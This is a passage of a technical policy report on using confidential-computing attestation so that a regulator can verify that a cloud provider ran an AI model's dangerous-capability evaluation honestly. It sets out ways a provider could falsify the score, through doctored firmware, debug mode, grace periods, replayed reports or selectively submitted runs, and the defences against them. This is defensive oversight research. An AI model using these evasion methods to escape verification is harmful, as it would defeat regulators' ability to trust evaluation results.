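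The steps for installing a fix depend on the component. The provider can update the TDX module without a reboot if its hypervisor supports this, but a fix that comes with the BIOS, the firmware that starts the machine, requires a reboot. The provider must then register the machine with Intel again and fetch a new PCK certificate.

Intel publishes its version data in two sets. The "early" set reflects a recovery from about the day of public disclosure. The "standard" set, which verifiers receive by default, commonly follows 12 months later. Intel's *Platform Security Guidance* gives the dates for recovery number 21, which fixes flaws in the TDX module that let software read or write outside permitted memory. It entered the early set on 10 February 2026 and will enter the standard set on 10 February 2027.

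In December 2026, the result can depend on which set of recovery data the verifier uses. Recovery 21 requires version 1.5.24 of the TDX module on fourth-generation Xeon processors, while recovery 20 requires only 1.5.16. If a machine still has 1.5.16 but is otherwise current, a verifier using the default data would get UpToDate, while Intel's own verification service, Trust Authority, would return OutOfDate because it applies new recovery data immediately. A verifier can also request a particular recovery by number from Intel's server, and a good policy specifies which data to use.

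Even the early set can lag behind what is publicly known. When Intel published an August 2026 advisory about certain Xeon 6 processors, it had already released corrected microcode but described the matching TCB recovery as "planned". Until a recovery takes effect, the status label may not distinguish machines with the fix from machines without it. Intel also disclosed a flaw in TDX modules up to version 1.5.28 on the fourth-generation Xeons, so a machine can satisfy recovery 21 and still have a published vulnerability. UpToDate therefore means the machine meets the newest level in the data the verifier consulted, which is weaker than Intel's definition, under which no known advisories apply.

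Intel stops assessing old processors for vulnerabilities after an announced date. From the next recovery onwards, it gives them no positive status, whether or not anyone has found a flaw.

Intel's data and software have also contained mistakes. In *Trusted Computing Base Recovery 19 Update*, a post on Intel's forum, Scott_R_Intel reported that the early data for May 2025 had been "over-enforcing" the requirements. Some machines needed a BIOS update to get the best status when a simpler microcode load should have been enough. An error like this causes good reports to be rejected. A fault in Intel's verification library was more dangerous, because it could leave advisories out of the list it returned. The status and date were still correct, but a policy that barred particular advisories could have accepted reports from machines those advisories affected. Intel fixed the fault in late 2025.

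In August 2026, Intel (2026) announced that the same library had a high-severity vulnerability that could undermine the integrity of measurements. The regulator therefore also has to trust the verifier's software, which needs patching like any other software.

### How long to tolerate an old version

A policy that accepts only UpToDate will reject many honest machines in the weeks after a recovery, because cloud companies need time to patch their fleets and customers may also have to change their software. Intel's *SGX Attestation Technical Details* warns that an immediate change of status could deny service to a large percentage of a relying party's users. Intel says an out-of-date status is fairly common after a recovery and offers ways to tolerate it within limits.

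One of its sample policies accepts a report if the status is acceptable or if the machine's TCB level is less than seven months old. According to a comment in the sample, both conditions are necessary, but the policy as written requires only one.

The seven months run from the date of the machine's level, not the date of the new fix. A machine at a level dated 12 August 2025 would be acceptable until 12 March 2026. Recovery 21 made such machines outdated on 10 February, so their operator would have had about a month to act. The machine in Intel's sample data, with its 2018 date, would get no grace period.

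Intel's reasoning suits a customer who trusts the provider to help keep attackers out, but the regulator in the example is checking the provider itself. The provider learns of the flaw through public disclosure and decides when to patch. During a grace period, a dishonest provider could leave one machine unpatched, exploit the flaw and obtain a report that the policy accepts.

Flashbots' *TDX Security Update 2026.08.11* (2026) shows that whether a flaw matters depends on whom the verifier distrusts. Flashbots, which builds software for the Ethereum blockchain and runs some of it in TDX, wrote that two newly disclosed flaws did not affect its BuilderNet system because that system had no untrusted privileged users. It still planned to patch those hosts soon. A regulator could not make the same argument, because the provider is a privileged user the regulator does not trust.

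How soon a policy should require a fix also depends on the kind of flaw. Intel rated the August flaw in the TDX module as a high risk to confidentiality and no risk to integrity. The flaw might expose the weights of M without letting anybody change S. The developer would then have more reason to insist on the fix than the regulator would, unless the leak could expose a key that software in the virtual machine uses to sign its results. A policy can reflect such differences by rejecting reports affected by certain advisories from the first day and allowing time to fix others.

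A single run of E needs no grace period, because the provider can choose a patched machine or the regulator can wait a few weeks for one. Tolerance is easier to justify when a provider has to attest a service that runs all day, because rejecting its reports might interrupt the service. *A Framework for Continuous Remote Attestation in Confidential Computing Environments* (Spina, Warner and colleagues, 2026), a draft from the research organisation MITRE, includes a middle verdict, "alert", between pass and fail. A regulator could use it to keep a machine with overdue patches in service while recording that its evidence is weaker.

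### Settings, measurements and the GPU

Debug mode helps developers find faults in a confidential virtual machine by letting the host read and alter what the hardware would otherwise protect. The report records that debug mode was on, but the launch measurement does not change, because MRTD covers the contents of the virtual machine and how the hypervisor built it. A provider could therefore launch the approved image in debug mode, edit S in memory and obtain a genuine signature over the right measurement, so a grace period for debug mode makes no sense.

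Other settings require judgement. A Rust library for checking AMD reports, listed in the catalogue Rust Digger, has separate switches for rejecting debug mode, migration helpers and simultaneous multithreading. Multithreading lets two programs share a processor core, which can make it easier for one to spy on the other. The library can also require that the virtual machine's owner signed its launch identity. On AMD machines, a policy should also check the privilege level of the software that requested the report, since less privileged software could otherwise supply data in the name of the more privileged part.

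Comparing the nonce and the measurements is simple once the verifier has the right values. The regulator already has the nonce because it generated it, although a matching nonce does not rule out every kind of relayed report. The person who knows what measurements the approved software should produce is often not the person who follows firmware advisories, so Intel's appraisal software takes separate policies for the platform and the workload.

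NVIDIA publishes reference integrity manifests, which list known-good measurements of GPU firmware, and its Remote Attestation Service checks the GPU's evidence against them. A match shows that the firmware is genuine but not that it is recent, because an old release could match its own manifest. The policy should therefore also set a minimum version.

If every check passes, the verifier signs a result. Google Cloud's verifier issues a token in a standard format, the Entity Attestation Token. Recipients can check it with a public key or, if they are offline, with a root certificate. The token's contents matter as much as the signature, because a bare "accepted" would not show which version data and policy the verifier used. Intel's token includes the machine's status, the date of its TCB level and the relevant advisories, according to Intel's *Attestation Tokens*. A regulator who receives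 these details can apply a stricter rule than the verifier did.

### A sample policy and three reports

A policy for the running example could be this short:

```
policy "E on M, third edition"

  cpu root          Intel's root certificate, from the regulator's copy
  version data      Intel's early set, less than 24 hours old
  allowed status    UpToDate
                    SWHardeningNeeded, if this image has the mitigation
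  grace period      none
  debug mode        off
  migration helper  none
  nonce             the one sent for this run
  MRTD              value for the approved virtual firmware
  RTMR0 to RTMR2    values for the approved settings, kernel and E
  RTMR3             copy into the result
  gpu root          NVIDIA's root certificate, from the regulator's copy
  gpu mode          confidential computing on
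  gpu firmware      matches NVIDIA's manifest, at or above minimum version
```

RTMR3 holds the hashes of M and D if E records them. This policy copies the register's value into the result without checking it, so that the regulator can separately compare it with the developer's declaration.

The provider now submits reports from three runs on 1 December 2026, all on fourth-generation Xeons. The measurements are identical, and in each case the score S is under the limit.

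| Check | Report 1 | Report 2 | Report 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain, revocation and signature | Valid | Valid | Valid |
| TDX module | Later than 1.5.28 | 1.5.16 | Later than 1.5.28 |
| Status | UpToDate | OutOfDate | UpToDate |
| Debug mode | Off | Off | On |
| Nonce | Matches | Matches | Matches |
| Measurements | Match | Match | Match |
| GPU evidence | Valid | Valid | Valid |
| Verdict | Accepted | Rejected: security version | Rejected: debug mode |

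The verifier accepts report 1 and signs a result containing the measurements and the hash of the results file.

Report 2 fails because the machine lacks the fixes from recovery 21. The failure doesn't mean that anyone exploited the flaws, and S may well be right. But software on the host might have been able to interfere with the TDX module, so the regulator cannot tell whether the run was manipulated. The provider should update the module and run E again. The same report would have passed with Intel's default version data.

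The hardware behind report 3 was fully patched, and an engineer may have forgotten to turn off debug mode after testing. But with debug mode on, the provider could have changed anything in the virtual machine, including S, so the matching measurements show only what the machine contained at the start. Further documents from the provider cannot rule out such changes, so E has to run again with debug mode off.

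### What an accepted report supports

If the verifier has done its work correctly, report 1 supports this statement:

*A key that Intel has certified, for hardware at security version v, signed a record that the hardware had launched an environment with measurement m and that software in this environment had supplied data d.*

Here m stands for MRTD together with the run-time registers, and d for the nonce and the hash of the results file. For an AMD report the certified key is a VCEK or VLEK. The statement does not mention M, D or S, and it mentions E only as part of a hash. To get from here to the provider's claim that E ran on M with D and obtained S, the regulator needs all of the following to be true as well:

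- The hardware had no exploitable flaw that the version check missed, and nobody had extracted the signing key.
- Intel and NVIDIA certified only keys that belong to genuine hardware.
- Whoever ran the verifier applied the policy honestly, with current data and patched software.
- The measurement m is the one that the declared version of E produces, together with approved firmware and an approved kernel.
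- The software stayed intact until E finished. Spina and colleagues warn that a workload can pass its start-up check and later load unauthorised code or fall victim to an attack on its kernel.
- E hashed the model and the data that it actually used, and these hashes match M and D.
- E computed S itself, and no other software in the virtual machine could write the results file or choose d.
- The report belongs to this run and this machine, and the provider did not replay it or relay it from elsewhere.
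- The GPU in the bundle is the one on which M ran.
- The provider did not run E ten times and submit only the report with the lowest score.
- E is a good test of whether M helps people build weapons.

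## Who runs the check, and what the provider still controls

The sample policy for E on M requires MRTD to equal the value for the approved virtual firmware. On a public cloud, the provider normally supplies both the firmware and that value. It could write firmware that changes S after E has finished, and publish that firmware's hash as the approved value. The chip would measure the firmware accurately, the signature would verify and the values would match. The regulator would then accept a report that still depended on trusting the provider.

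A speaker at FOSDEM (2024), an open-source software conference, made a similar point about every company whose software runs in the machine. Outsiders can confirm that the software is authentic, but they can't determine what it does unless they can rebuild it. A provider that also runs the verification service can cheat even more simply by signing "accepted" regardless of what the report contains.

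Confidential computing is supposed to remove this dependence by keeping the provider's software out of the trusted computing base, an aim that ANSSI, the French cybersecurity agency, also describes. But a confidential virtual machine needs its own firmware to boot, and some clouds add more software, so the trusted computing base ends up including the provider's code again.

### Five cloud products compared

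In March 2025, Eisoldt and colleagues examined how far the largest clouds had excluded themselves from their customers' workloads. They assumed a provider that controls the hypervisor and the host operating system and wants to read or alter what runs in the TEE. They also assumed that the hardware works as designed and ignored side channels (leaks through timing and similar clues), so their findings are about how the clouds put their products together.

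For each product, they asked whether a customer can tell its own virtual machine from an impostor, what the measurements cover, and which parts of the trusted computing base an outsider can verify. They counted a measurement as verifiable only if an outsider could reproduce it. With closed-source firmware, the customer can compare the hash with a value from the provider but cannot derive that value.

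The study covers Azure, AWS and Google Cloud, chosen for their market share. It excludes Nitro Enclaves because Amazon is both the hardware vendor and the cloud provider, and Azure's TDX machines because they were still in preview. The last column of the table compares the study's findings with the providers' current documents.

| Product | Finding in March 2025 | Position now |
|---|---|---|
| Azure virtual machines, SEV-SNP | The chip measures a closed-source Microsoft layer, and a customer cannot get a nonce into the report | Microsoft documents a field that can carry a nonce, and its newer TDX machines use an open-source layer |
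| Azure containers, SEV-SNP | The report includes the customer's rules for what may run, but closed-source Microsoft software enforces them | Microsoft's public log of software releases does not list this product |
| AWS virtual machines, SEV-SNP | The firmware is open source and reproducible, but the measurement does not cover the operating system | A newer AWS service covers the operating system, under Amazon's signature |
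| Google virtual machines, SEV-SNP | The firmware is closed source, and the measurement does not cover the operating system | Google publishes the binary and signed hashes, but no source |
| Google virtual machines, TDX | The report covers the operating system, but closed-source firmware takes those measurements | As above, and Google now writes the virtual machine's identity into the report |

None of the five providers let a customer trust only the chip maker. AWS came closest on firmware, but its import tool alters the customer's image before launch and does not let the customer export the result, so the customer could not work out the right hash for its own operating system.

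These products still offer some protection, so Eisoldt and colleagues go too far in concluding that they are, strictly speaking, superfluous. A rogue administrator cannot simply copy M out of memory, and a provider that wants to change S has to build the tampering into firmware or an image instead of editing memory from the host. That takes more preparation and usually more people. But a provider willing to do it could still get a false score past the regulator.

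### Microsoft's intermediate layer

Azure places a program called a paravisor inside the confidential virtual machine, underneath the customer's operating system. Microsoft built it so that customers could move mostly unmodified operating systems into confidential machines. On AMD chips, the paravisor runs at the most privileged of four levels and the customer's operating system at a less privileged one. On Intel chips, the customer's operating system runs in a second virtual machine nested inside the paravisor's, according to the Linux kernel documentation's *Confidential Computing VMs*.

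The chip therefore measures the paravisor and the virtual firmware, both of which come from Microsoft. The customer's kernel appears only in the registers of a virtual TPM, which the paravisor runs. Microsoft's design document implies three steps for a regulator who wants to know what booted:

1. Check the chip's report, which contains the paravisor's measurement and a hash covering the virtual TPM's public key.
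2. Use that key to check the virtual TPM's signature over its registers.
3. Replay the boot log to see which kernel and boot files produce those register values.

The second and third steps are only as reliable as the paravisor, because a tampered paravisor could falsify the registers. Tampering would change the paravisor's own measurement, but so would any routine update, and in either case the regulator would have to ask Microsoft whether the new value was good.

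Suzaki (2026) tested this on live machines in *Lesson from Cloud Confidential Computing Remote Attestation Sample*. On Azure's TDX machines, all four run-time registers contained zeros, while on Google's the first three held measurements. The sample policy's rule for RTMR0 to RTMR2 would be useless on Azure, so the regulator would have to write a new one for the virtual TPM.

Some of what Eisoldt and colleagues reported about Azure is now out of date. They found that the paravisor fetched the chip's report only once, at boot, and that customers could not add data to it, so an old report could pass for a new one. Microsoft now documents a 64-byte field that customers can fill and that is included in the hash in the chip's report. In November 2025, Microsoft employee simranparkhe announced in *Azure Intel® TDX confidential VMs momentum* that the new TDX machines would be the first to use OpenHCL,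 an open-source paravisor. *Attested, Transparent, Sovereign* (Russinovich, 2026) lists those machines as generally available.

The regulator can now read the source code of a Microsoft paravisor, but this helps only if somebody can show that the measured binary was built from that code. According to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, an essay by an engineer at the blockchain company Ritual, Microsoft offers no reproducible build that would allow this.

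In Azure's TDX preview only, customers who want to rely less on Azure can supply their own attestation, key management and disk encryption, according to Microsoft's *Azure confidential virtual machines FAQ*. They still receive the hardware evidence through the virtual TPM.

### Google's signed firmware

Software inside Google's confidential virtual machines can request a report directly from the hardware, with no layer in between. Google still manages the virtual firmware, which customers cannot replace.

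Google signs a "launch endorsement" for its firmware releases, and Google Cloud's *Verify a Confidential VM instance's firmware* explains how to use it. The regulator takes the MRTD value from the report and downloads the file named after it from Google's public storage. The regulator then checks the file's signature against Google's root certificate and confirms that the file lists that MRTD value. It can also download the firmware and hash it.

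This shows that the machine started with Google's official, unmodified firmware, but not what that firmware does. The Ritual essay reports that Google builds it with proprietary tools from an internal version of the open-source original, and has not published the source. An expert could still reverse-engineer the binary. This is slow, but a regulator could commission the analysis once and use the result for every run on the same firmware release.

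The firmware is especially important on TDX because it writes the early entries in the run-time registers, so a backdoor in it would cast doubt on all the later entries.

Publishing the source would still leave a gap, because the host also gives each virtual machine ACPI tables. These describe the hardware to the operating system and can contain small programs that the kernel executes. The essay describes an attack called BadAML, in which a malicious host uses these programs to read and write the virtual machine's encrypted memory. TDX firmware can record the tables in RTMR0, but Google signs no expected values for them, so a regulator who saw an unfamiliar RTMR0 would have nothing from Google to compare it with.

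Google has also started to identify its virtual machines in their attestation reports. Google's *TDX CVM attestation and provenance* describes how the company puts a hash of the project, zone and instance number in the MROWNER field. Like anything in that field, the hash is only the provider's own statement.

### Amazon as the root of trust

Nitro Enclaves rely on Amazon's signature alone. AWS's *Verifying the root of trust* names the Nitro Hypervisor, which is Amazon's software, as the root of trust. AWS also tells verifiers to turn off revocation-list checks when they validate the certificates, so they lack the standard way to learn that a key has been stolen.

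The Ritual essay nevertheless calls Nitro the cleanest model of the three, since every large cloud requires trust in the operator and Nitro needs only one chain of signatures. That reasoning is fair for a customer who already trusts Amazon, but it does not help a regulator testing Amazon's claim.

In September 2025, AWS (2025) extended attestation to ordinary virtual machines, including those with GPUs and other AI chips. The customer builds an image together with a reference measurement, and a virtual TPM called NitroTPM reports what booted. This covers the operating system, which the SEV-SNP measurement did not. But NitroTPM runs outside the virtual machine and the hypervisor signs its statements, which is why Eisoldt and colleagues had refused to count it.

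The new service's attestation document also doesn't reveal changes to the early boot code, which AWS controls. According to AWS's *NitroTPM Attestation Document contents*, the two registers for that code always hold constant values so that AWS can update it safely. If Google or Microsoft changed its firmware, by contrast, the regulator would at least see a new number.

Amazon offers other kinds of assurance. *Overview of the AWS Nitro System* (Wilson, 2026) cites a 2023 review by the security firm NCC Group, which affirmed the system's security claims. It also describes the new Nitro Isolation Engine. Amazon has proved, in 330,000 lines of machine-checked mathematics, that the engine isolates virtual machines from one another. This is stronger evidence about the code than either of the other clouds gives for its firmware. But a regulator cannot use it to confirm that the server that ran E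 was running that code, and only Amazon signs a statement about that.

### Four kinds of verifier

Customers do not have to rely on the provider to check the report. According to Google Cloud's *Remote attestation overview*, they can use Google's service, use Intel's, or build their own verifier.

| Who runs the verifier | What it sees | What it signs | Who could make it lie |
|---|---|---|---|
| The regulator, with open-source tools | The full report, certificates and boot log | Its own verdict, if anyone else needs one | Its own staff, or whoever could plant a fault in the tools |
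| The provider (Google Cloud Attestation, Microsoft Azure Attestation) | Evidence from the provider's own machine | A token with its findings | The provider |
| The chip maker (Intel Trust Authority, NVIDIA's attestation service) | Evidence from the CPU or GPU | A token with its findings | The chip maker, or a government that can compel it |
| An outside company (DigiCert with Google Cloud) | Not yet clear | A statement that systems in Google's cloud are authentic and untampered | DigiCert, and perhaps Google, if DigiCert relies on Google's data |

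The regulator's own verifier is the best choice for a case like E on M. It is also practical, since Suzaki checked reports from AWS, Azure, Google and the Japanese provider Sakura with free tools. Google wrote some of these tools, including go-tdx-guest, but the regulator can read their code and run them on its own computers.

With Google Cloud's service, Google keeps the reference values, writes the appraisal policy and signs the result, all for machines it owns. The relying party still has to check the resulting token. NCC Group (2025) reviewed Confidential Space, Google's service for running containers in a TEE, and warned that customers might forget to check one entry in the token. A workload running on a debug image could then gain access meant only for the production version. An NCC Group review that covered the verifier drew partly on Google's design documents and its engineers' replies,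 so it was not wholly independent.

Microsoft Azure Attestation lets the customer write the policy and runs inside an SGX enclave. Its certificate contains the enclave's attestation report, so a customer can verify the service itself. But the service is closed source, and in March 2025 customers had to rely on Microsoft to tell them the enclave's correct measurement.

Microsoft has since begun to record releases of the service in a public append-only log, called Signing Transparency. An entry can hold the source-code commit, the build number and the enclave's measurement. If Microsoft quietly deployed a version that accepted bad reports, anyone who compared the running enclave with the log would find either no entry for it or an entry that Microsoft could not remove. Microsoft notes that auditing focuses on the integrity of the entry and does not inspect its contents, so a bad version with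 a proper entry would pass. IOActive's *Microsoft Signing Transparency Service Security Assessment* (2025), which Microsoft commissioned, examined the log's security. Microsoft's list of covered services does not include the paravisor.

Google Cloud and Microsoft both support Intel Trust Authority for customers who need a verifier separate from the operator. On Intel machines, using it requires little additional trust from a regulator, because the report already depends on Intel's root key. It removes the risk that the provider falsifies the verdict. But Intel can't judge firmware whose source is secret any better than the regulator can. If the expected value for Azure's paravisor comes from Microsoft, Intel's signature confirms only that the machine ran what Microsoft said it should run.

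DigiCert, which issues website certificates, announced in June that it would act as an independent root of trust for confidential computing in Google's cloud (DigiCert, 2026). Help Net Security's *DigiCert brings independent trust validation to confidential computing environments* describes the aim but not what DigiCert inspects before it signs. If DigiCert examines source code and builds, its signature would be evidence about the firmware. If it only countersigns hashes that Google sends, the main benefit would be that Google could no longer give different customers different hashes without DigiCert's involvement.

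### Rules for running a verifier

*Verifier Governance* (2025), from an industry body called the Confidential Computing Consortium, proposes how a trustworthy verifier should operate. It distinguishes the company that owns the verifier's machines, the service that checks reports and the "tenant" that writes the policy, though one firm may fill several of these roles. The service must run the expected code, apply the tenant's current policy and keep tamper-evident logs of policies, keys and decisions, including who approved each change.

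The logs guard against a cheat that checking the final token would miss. A provider could add the hash of doctored firmware to the reference values, run E, and then delete the hash. The token would have a valid signature, and anyone who read the policy afterward would see nothing wrong. With a proper log, an auditor could see that the hash had been added and deleted.

The Consortium also concedes that if a cloud company runs the verifier and acts maliciously, customers may not be fully protected from it. It requires the logs but only suggests a separate verifier isolated from the cloud, a decentralised one, or continuous monitoring. A regulator should put more weight on a separate verifier than on logs, because a separate verifier prevents the problem and a log only helps to discover it.

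The paper's model also doesn't quite fit the regulator's situation. It assumes that the machine under test and the party relying on the result typically belong to the same tenant, as when a company checks its own software in somebody else's data centre. *Vordr* (Koirala, Vuong and colleagues, 2026) likewise describes current attestation as limited to two parties, the cloud and the owner of the virtual machine. In the case of E on M, the provider owns the machine, the developer rents it, and the regulator relies on the report. The regulator has to take the tenant's role in the model, because otherwise the provider or the developer writes the policy for judging its own claim.

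### Why trust the provider anyway?

Cloud companies have good reasons not to betray their customers. Wilson says nobody has any mechanism for logging in to Nitro hosts or reading a customer's memory, and that AWS's service terms make this restriction binding. Microsoft says it has no procedure for giving employees access to a confidential virtual machine, even when the customer asks. Dionna Glaze, who worked on firmware transparency at Google before leaving for Apple, called it a mistake to try to remove the host from the trusted parties. The Ritual essay quotes her view that ordering staff to steal from customers makes no business sense because "one whistleblower destroys your multi-billion dollar business".

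The argument is persuasive for theft, but a false score harms different people. If the provider helps to lower S, the developer gets a release it otherwise wouldn't have had, so it has no reason to complain. The people at risk from M don't know the run happened. An employee might still speak out, but no customer will be looking for signs of fraud. If the provider and the developer are the same firm, there may be no outside customer.

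Contracts have the same weakness. AWS's terms protect its customers, who could choose not to enforce them, and the regulator is not a party to them. The law can also discourage providers from giving up control. Eisoldt and colleagues suggest that laws such as the US CLOUD Act, which can compel providers to hand over data, may be one reason why clouds keep control of so much of the stack. Such laws mainly threaten the secrecy of M and D, not the honesty of S.

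Published firmware values are the strongest part of the providers' case because they do not depend on anyone's motives. To use doctored firmware under the normal procedure, Google would have to sign its hash, and a regulator who kept the signed file would have lasting proof of what Google had approved. If the regulator also accepted only firmware published, say, a month before the run, and kept a copy of every binary, the provider could not prepare a special version for one evaluation. A backdoor in the general release would still remain until someone found it.

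*A Confidential Computing Transparency Framework for a Comprehensive Trust Chain* (2024) observes that greater openness, through open-source firmware, technical documentation and outside audits, requires investment with unclear returns. Providers might see a clearer return if a regulator refused attestation reports from machines with secret firmware.

### Requiring technical exclusion

Eisoldt and colleagues report that gematik, a certification body for Germany's digital health systems, already requires TEEs for electronic patient records, a confidential health cloud and the services that confirm patients' identities. Under a principle called provider exclusion, the companies that run the infrastructure must be technically unable to build profiles of users or reach the cryptographic keys, so a promise not to do so is not enough.

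By the standard of Eisoldt and colleagues, none of the five cloud products would exclude the provider. Buying a product labelled "confidential" from a large cloud is therefore not enough to comply with gematik's rule, but an operator could still comply by adding protections or using other hardware.

gematik is mainly protecting secrets from the provider, while the regulator in the example needs a result that the provider could not have falsified. The rule could carry over in this form: *no report counts if its acceptance depends on software, a reference value or a signature that only the provider can vouch for.* Nitro would fail because of the signature, and Azure and Google would fail because of the firmware.

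Rented bare-metal servers come closer to meeting it, because the tenant can install its own software from the virtual machine's firmware up. According to the Ritual essay, the French company OVH announced such servers with TDX in 2024, with no proprietary firmware in the attestation chain. But in the example, the tenant is the developer of M, who wants a low score at least as much as the provider does. The regulator itself would therefore have to specify the firmware and be able to read its source code.

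## Matching the measured image to the declared one

A regulator who has read every line of the firmware, the kernel and E still receives only a few 48-byte hashes in the report. The verifier has to connect the source code to those hashes through a chain:

source code → build → image → expected measurement → reported measurement

The build turns source code into an image, the set of files that the machine loads. The expected measurement, or reference value, is calculated from the image, and the verifier compares it with the measurement in the report. If the provider does the build, it can add code that is not in the published source. If it supplies the reference value, it can supply the hash of a different image. If the machine uses settings or files that nobody measured, the two values can match even though E does something different from what the regulator read.

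### Calculating the expected measurement

The calculation repeats in software what the hardware does at launch. For AMD machines, virtee's open-source tool *sev-snp-measure* takes the firmware file, the kernel, the initial disk, the command line, and the number and type of virtual processors. It uses these to fill in the table of hashes for measured direct boot, apply AMD's update rule and print the final digest. The cloud provider Verda documents a script that runs the tool and compares its output with the report.

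The tool needs information about the processors because the starting memory includes a save area for each one, which holds its starting values. According to Google Cloud's *Confidential VM measurement register contents*, each save area goes into the hash chain separately, in order. The image containing E therefore has different measurements on machines with 8 and 16 virtual processors, even though every file is identical.

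For Intel machines, the verifier calculates MRTD and each run-time register separately. COCOON's *TDX and Guest Images* describes an image whose command line includes a hash of the main file system, so that RTMR2 covers those files too. On Google's cloud, MRTD depends on the amount of memory as well as the firmware, because the measured pages include a description of the machine's memory regions. Google Cloud's signed file can therefore list many MRTD values for a single firmware release, each tied to an amount of memory. If the regulator calculated the value for 64 gigabytes and the provider ran E on a machine with 128, the values would differ, and the regulator could not tell from the hash whether the cause was extra memory or a backdoor.

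Outsiders also need to know how the provider's hypervisor sets up the machine. In *AMD SEV-SNP Launch Measurement Verification*, a post on a Google forum, staaason reported that they could download Google's firmware but found no tool to calculate its measurement. The available tools supported QEMU and Amazon's machines, whereas Google uses its own hypervisor. Another customer, fwoodruff, ran the same image on Google Cloud and on a bare-metal machine to check that Google had not added a firmware backdoor. MRTD, RTMR0 to RTMR2 and even the hash of the TDX module differed, so the comparison could not show whether Google had added one. Google's signing tool does handle Google's configurations, according to its main author, deeglaze, in *gce-tcb-verifier*.

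Vahldiek-Oberwagner and Melara of Intel warn in *Proving Attributes about Confidential Compute Services with Validation and Endorsement Services* that memory size and proprietary firmware can make measurements unusable for third parties. They propose a service, running in a TEE, that would work out the right value for each deployment. For a single run of E, the regulator can more simply specify the machine in its policy, say 16 virtual processors and 128 gigabytes of memory, and calculate one value for it. The regulator should not use whatever value the provider's machine first returns as the reference, because a backdoor might have been there from the start.

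### Four ways to establish the value

The easiest option is to accept a list from whoever built the image, as Google's customers do with its firmware. The verifier has to trust the publisher and how it guards its keys. deeglaze wanted to sign Google's values offline in a secure room, but could not get approval because it would take too much time. Google instead keeps its root key in a cloud hardware security module and signs with ordinary software keys, which it replaces often.

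A provenance statement relies on a separate builder. The usual framework is SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts), which sets out how to record where software came from and how it was built. A build service fetches a particular version of the source, builds it and signs a statement linking that version to the hash of the resulting image. The verifier checks the signature, confirms that the source version is the one the regulator reviewed, and calculates the expected measurement from the image. This takes little work once the service is set up. But as Practical CoCo's *Reproducibility* points out, the verifier must now trust the build system too. The builder may also be less independent of the provider than it appears. Microsoft owns GitHub, which runs one of the most popular build services, so GitHub's signature would add less assurance if the provider under examination were Microsoft's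 Azure.

Building the image inside an attested environment replaces some of the trust in the build service with trust in a chip maker. A TEE runs the compiler, hashes the source going in and the image coming out, and puts both hashes in its report. The verifier appraises this report like any other. The source can stay secret, which would help a regulator confirm that the image came from the version its contractor read under a confidentiality agreement.

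However, the build environment is also an image, so the verifier needs a reference value for it too. Vahldiek-Oberwagner and Melara face the same regress with their endorsement services and stop it at a root service, whose operator must submit the service's expected values and a certificate generated during its build. They had not yet implemented or evaluated the design.

With a reproducible build, the verifier doesn't have to trust the builder. It takes the published source and the specified versions of the build tools, builds the image itself and checks that the result is identical. Most software needs extra work to pass this test, because compilers and packaging tools tend to record details such as the time and the order of files. Flashbots' *Building Trust Through Reproducibility* describes using mkosi, a build system that produces bit-for-bit identical images from the same inputs and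 lists every Debian package they contain. A single program whose build varies can still prevent a match. In *Building Secure Ethereum Blocks on Minimal Intel TDX Confidential VMs*, Flashbots acknowledged that two programs in its image, Reth and Rbuilder, did not yet build reproducibly.

| Method | What the verifier does | Cost | Whom it trusts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published list | Checks a signature and looks up the reported value | Very low | The publisher |
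| Signed provenance | Checks the builder's signature, the source version and the image's hash | Low, once the build is automated | The build service |
| Attested build | Appraises the build machine's report, then checks the same hashes | Moderate, since the build environment needs a reference value of its own | The chip maker, and whoever vouches for the build environment |
| Reproducible build | Rebuilds the image and compares | High for each release, almost nothing for later runs | Its own compiler and build tools |

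The last three methods help only if somebody has read the source. A reproducible backdoor is still a backdoor.

Remote attestation has some value without reproducible builds, because a provider that signs a list or a provenance statement leaves evidence that can later show it lied. FOSDEM's *Reproducible builds for confidential computing* (2024) therefore goes too far when its subtitle calls attestation worthless without them. For E, though, the regulator has little reason to accept an image that can't be rebuilt. It can rebuild the image once, or pay a laboratory to do so, and use the resulting value for every run until the next release. Vahldiek-Oberwagner and Melara object that rebuilding scales poorly when many parties must establish trust while a service is running, but an evaluation has one regulator and plenty of notice.

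Tinfoil, a company that runs AI models in TEEs, makes its image reproducible so that auditors can rebuild it. The company considers rebuilding too slow to do on every connection, so its client software looks up the expected measurement in a transparency log.

### What a transparency log adds

A transparency log arranges its entries in a Merkle tree. It hashes every entry, then repeatedly hashes the results together in pairs until one root hash is left. The log's operator signs the root. Anyone can then check that an entry is in the log without downloading the rest.

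Suppose the log has eight entries, numbered 0 to 7, and entry 5 is the measurement of the image containing E. The proof consists of three hashes: h4, h67 and h0123. The digits show which entries each hash covers. In slightly simplified form, the verifier computes

```
h5    = H(entry 5)
h45   = H(h4 ‖ h5)
h4567 = H(h45 ‖ h67)
root  = H(h0123 ‖ h4567)
```

and compares the result with the signed root. If entry 5 were not in the log, the provider would need to find other inputs that happened to give the same root, which is infeasible with a sound hash function.

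Each doubling of the log adds one hash to the proof, so the proof for a log of a million entries (about 2²⁰) needs about 20 hashes, or 640 bytes with SHA-256. A similar short proof shows that today's log contains yesterday's entries unchanged.

If clients refuse unlogged images, a provider cannot show auditors one image and run another that is absent from the log. As with Microsoft's log, the provider can still log a bad image, which will go unnoticed if nobody inspects it. A regulator that insists on one exact image for E could do without a log. A log is more useful to a regulator that relies on the provider's reference values, because it records what the provider approved and when. If someone finds a backdoor in an image a year later, the regulator can work out which evaluations it affected.

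WhatsApp's Private Processing is an unusually well-documented example. Meta built it so that AI models could, for instance, summarise a user's messages without Meta being able to read them (Meta, *Building Private Processing for AI tools on WhatsApp*, 2025). It runs on AMD confidential virtual machines with NVIDIA GPUs. Meta submits the measurement of each image to Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, which signs a proof that the measurement is in a log. The WhatsApp app will not connect to a machine without such a proof.

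Meta hired the security firm Trail of Bits to review the system before launch. Six consultants spent 12 engineer-weeks on it in February 2025, with full access to the source code, and later checked Meta's fixes. Hess, Hussain and colleagues (2025) reported 28 findings, eight of high severity, in *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing Security Assessment with Fix Review*. Meta fully resolved 16 and partly resolved four. It left eight open, none rated above low severity.

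Several findings concerned the log. The app did not check which of Meta's logs a proof came from, so an engineer could have entered a malicious image in a test log that nobody monitored. Proofs also never expired, so Meta could have gone back to an old image after researchers published a flaw in it. Meta now restricts the app to a set of trusted logs, and proofs for images expire after three weeks.

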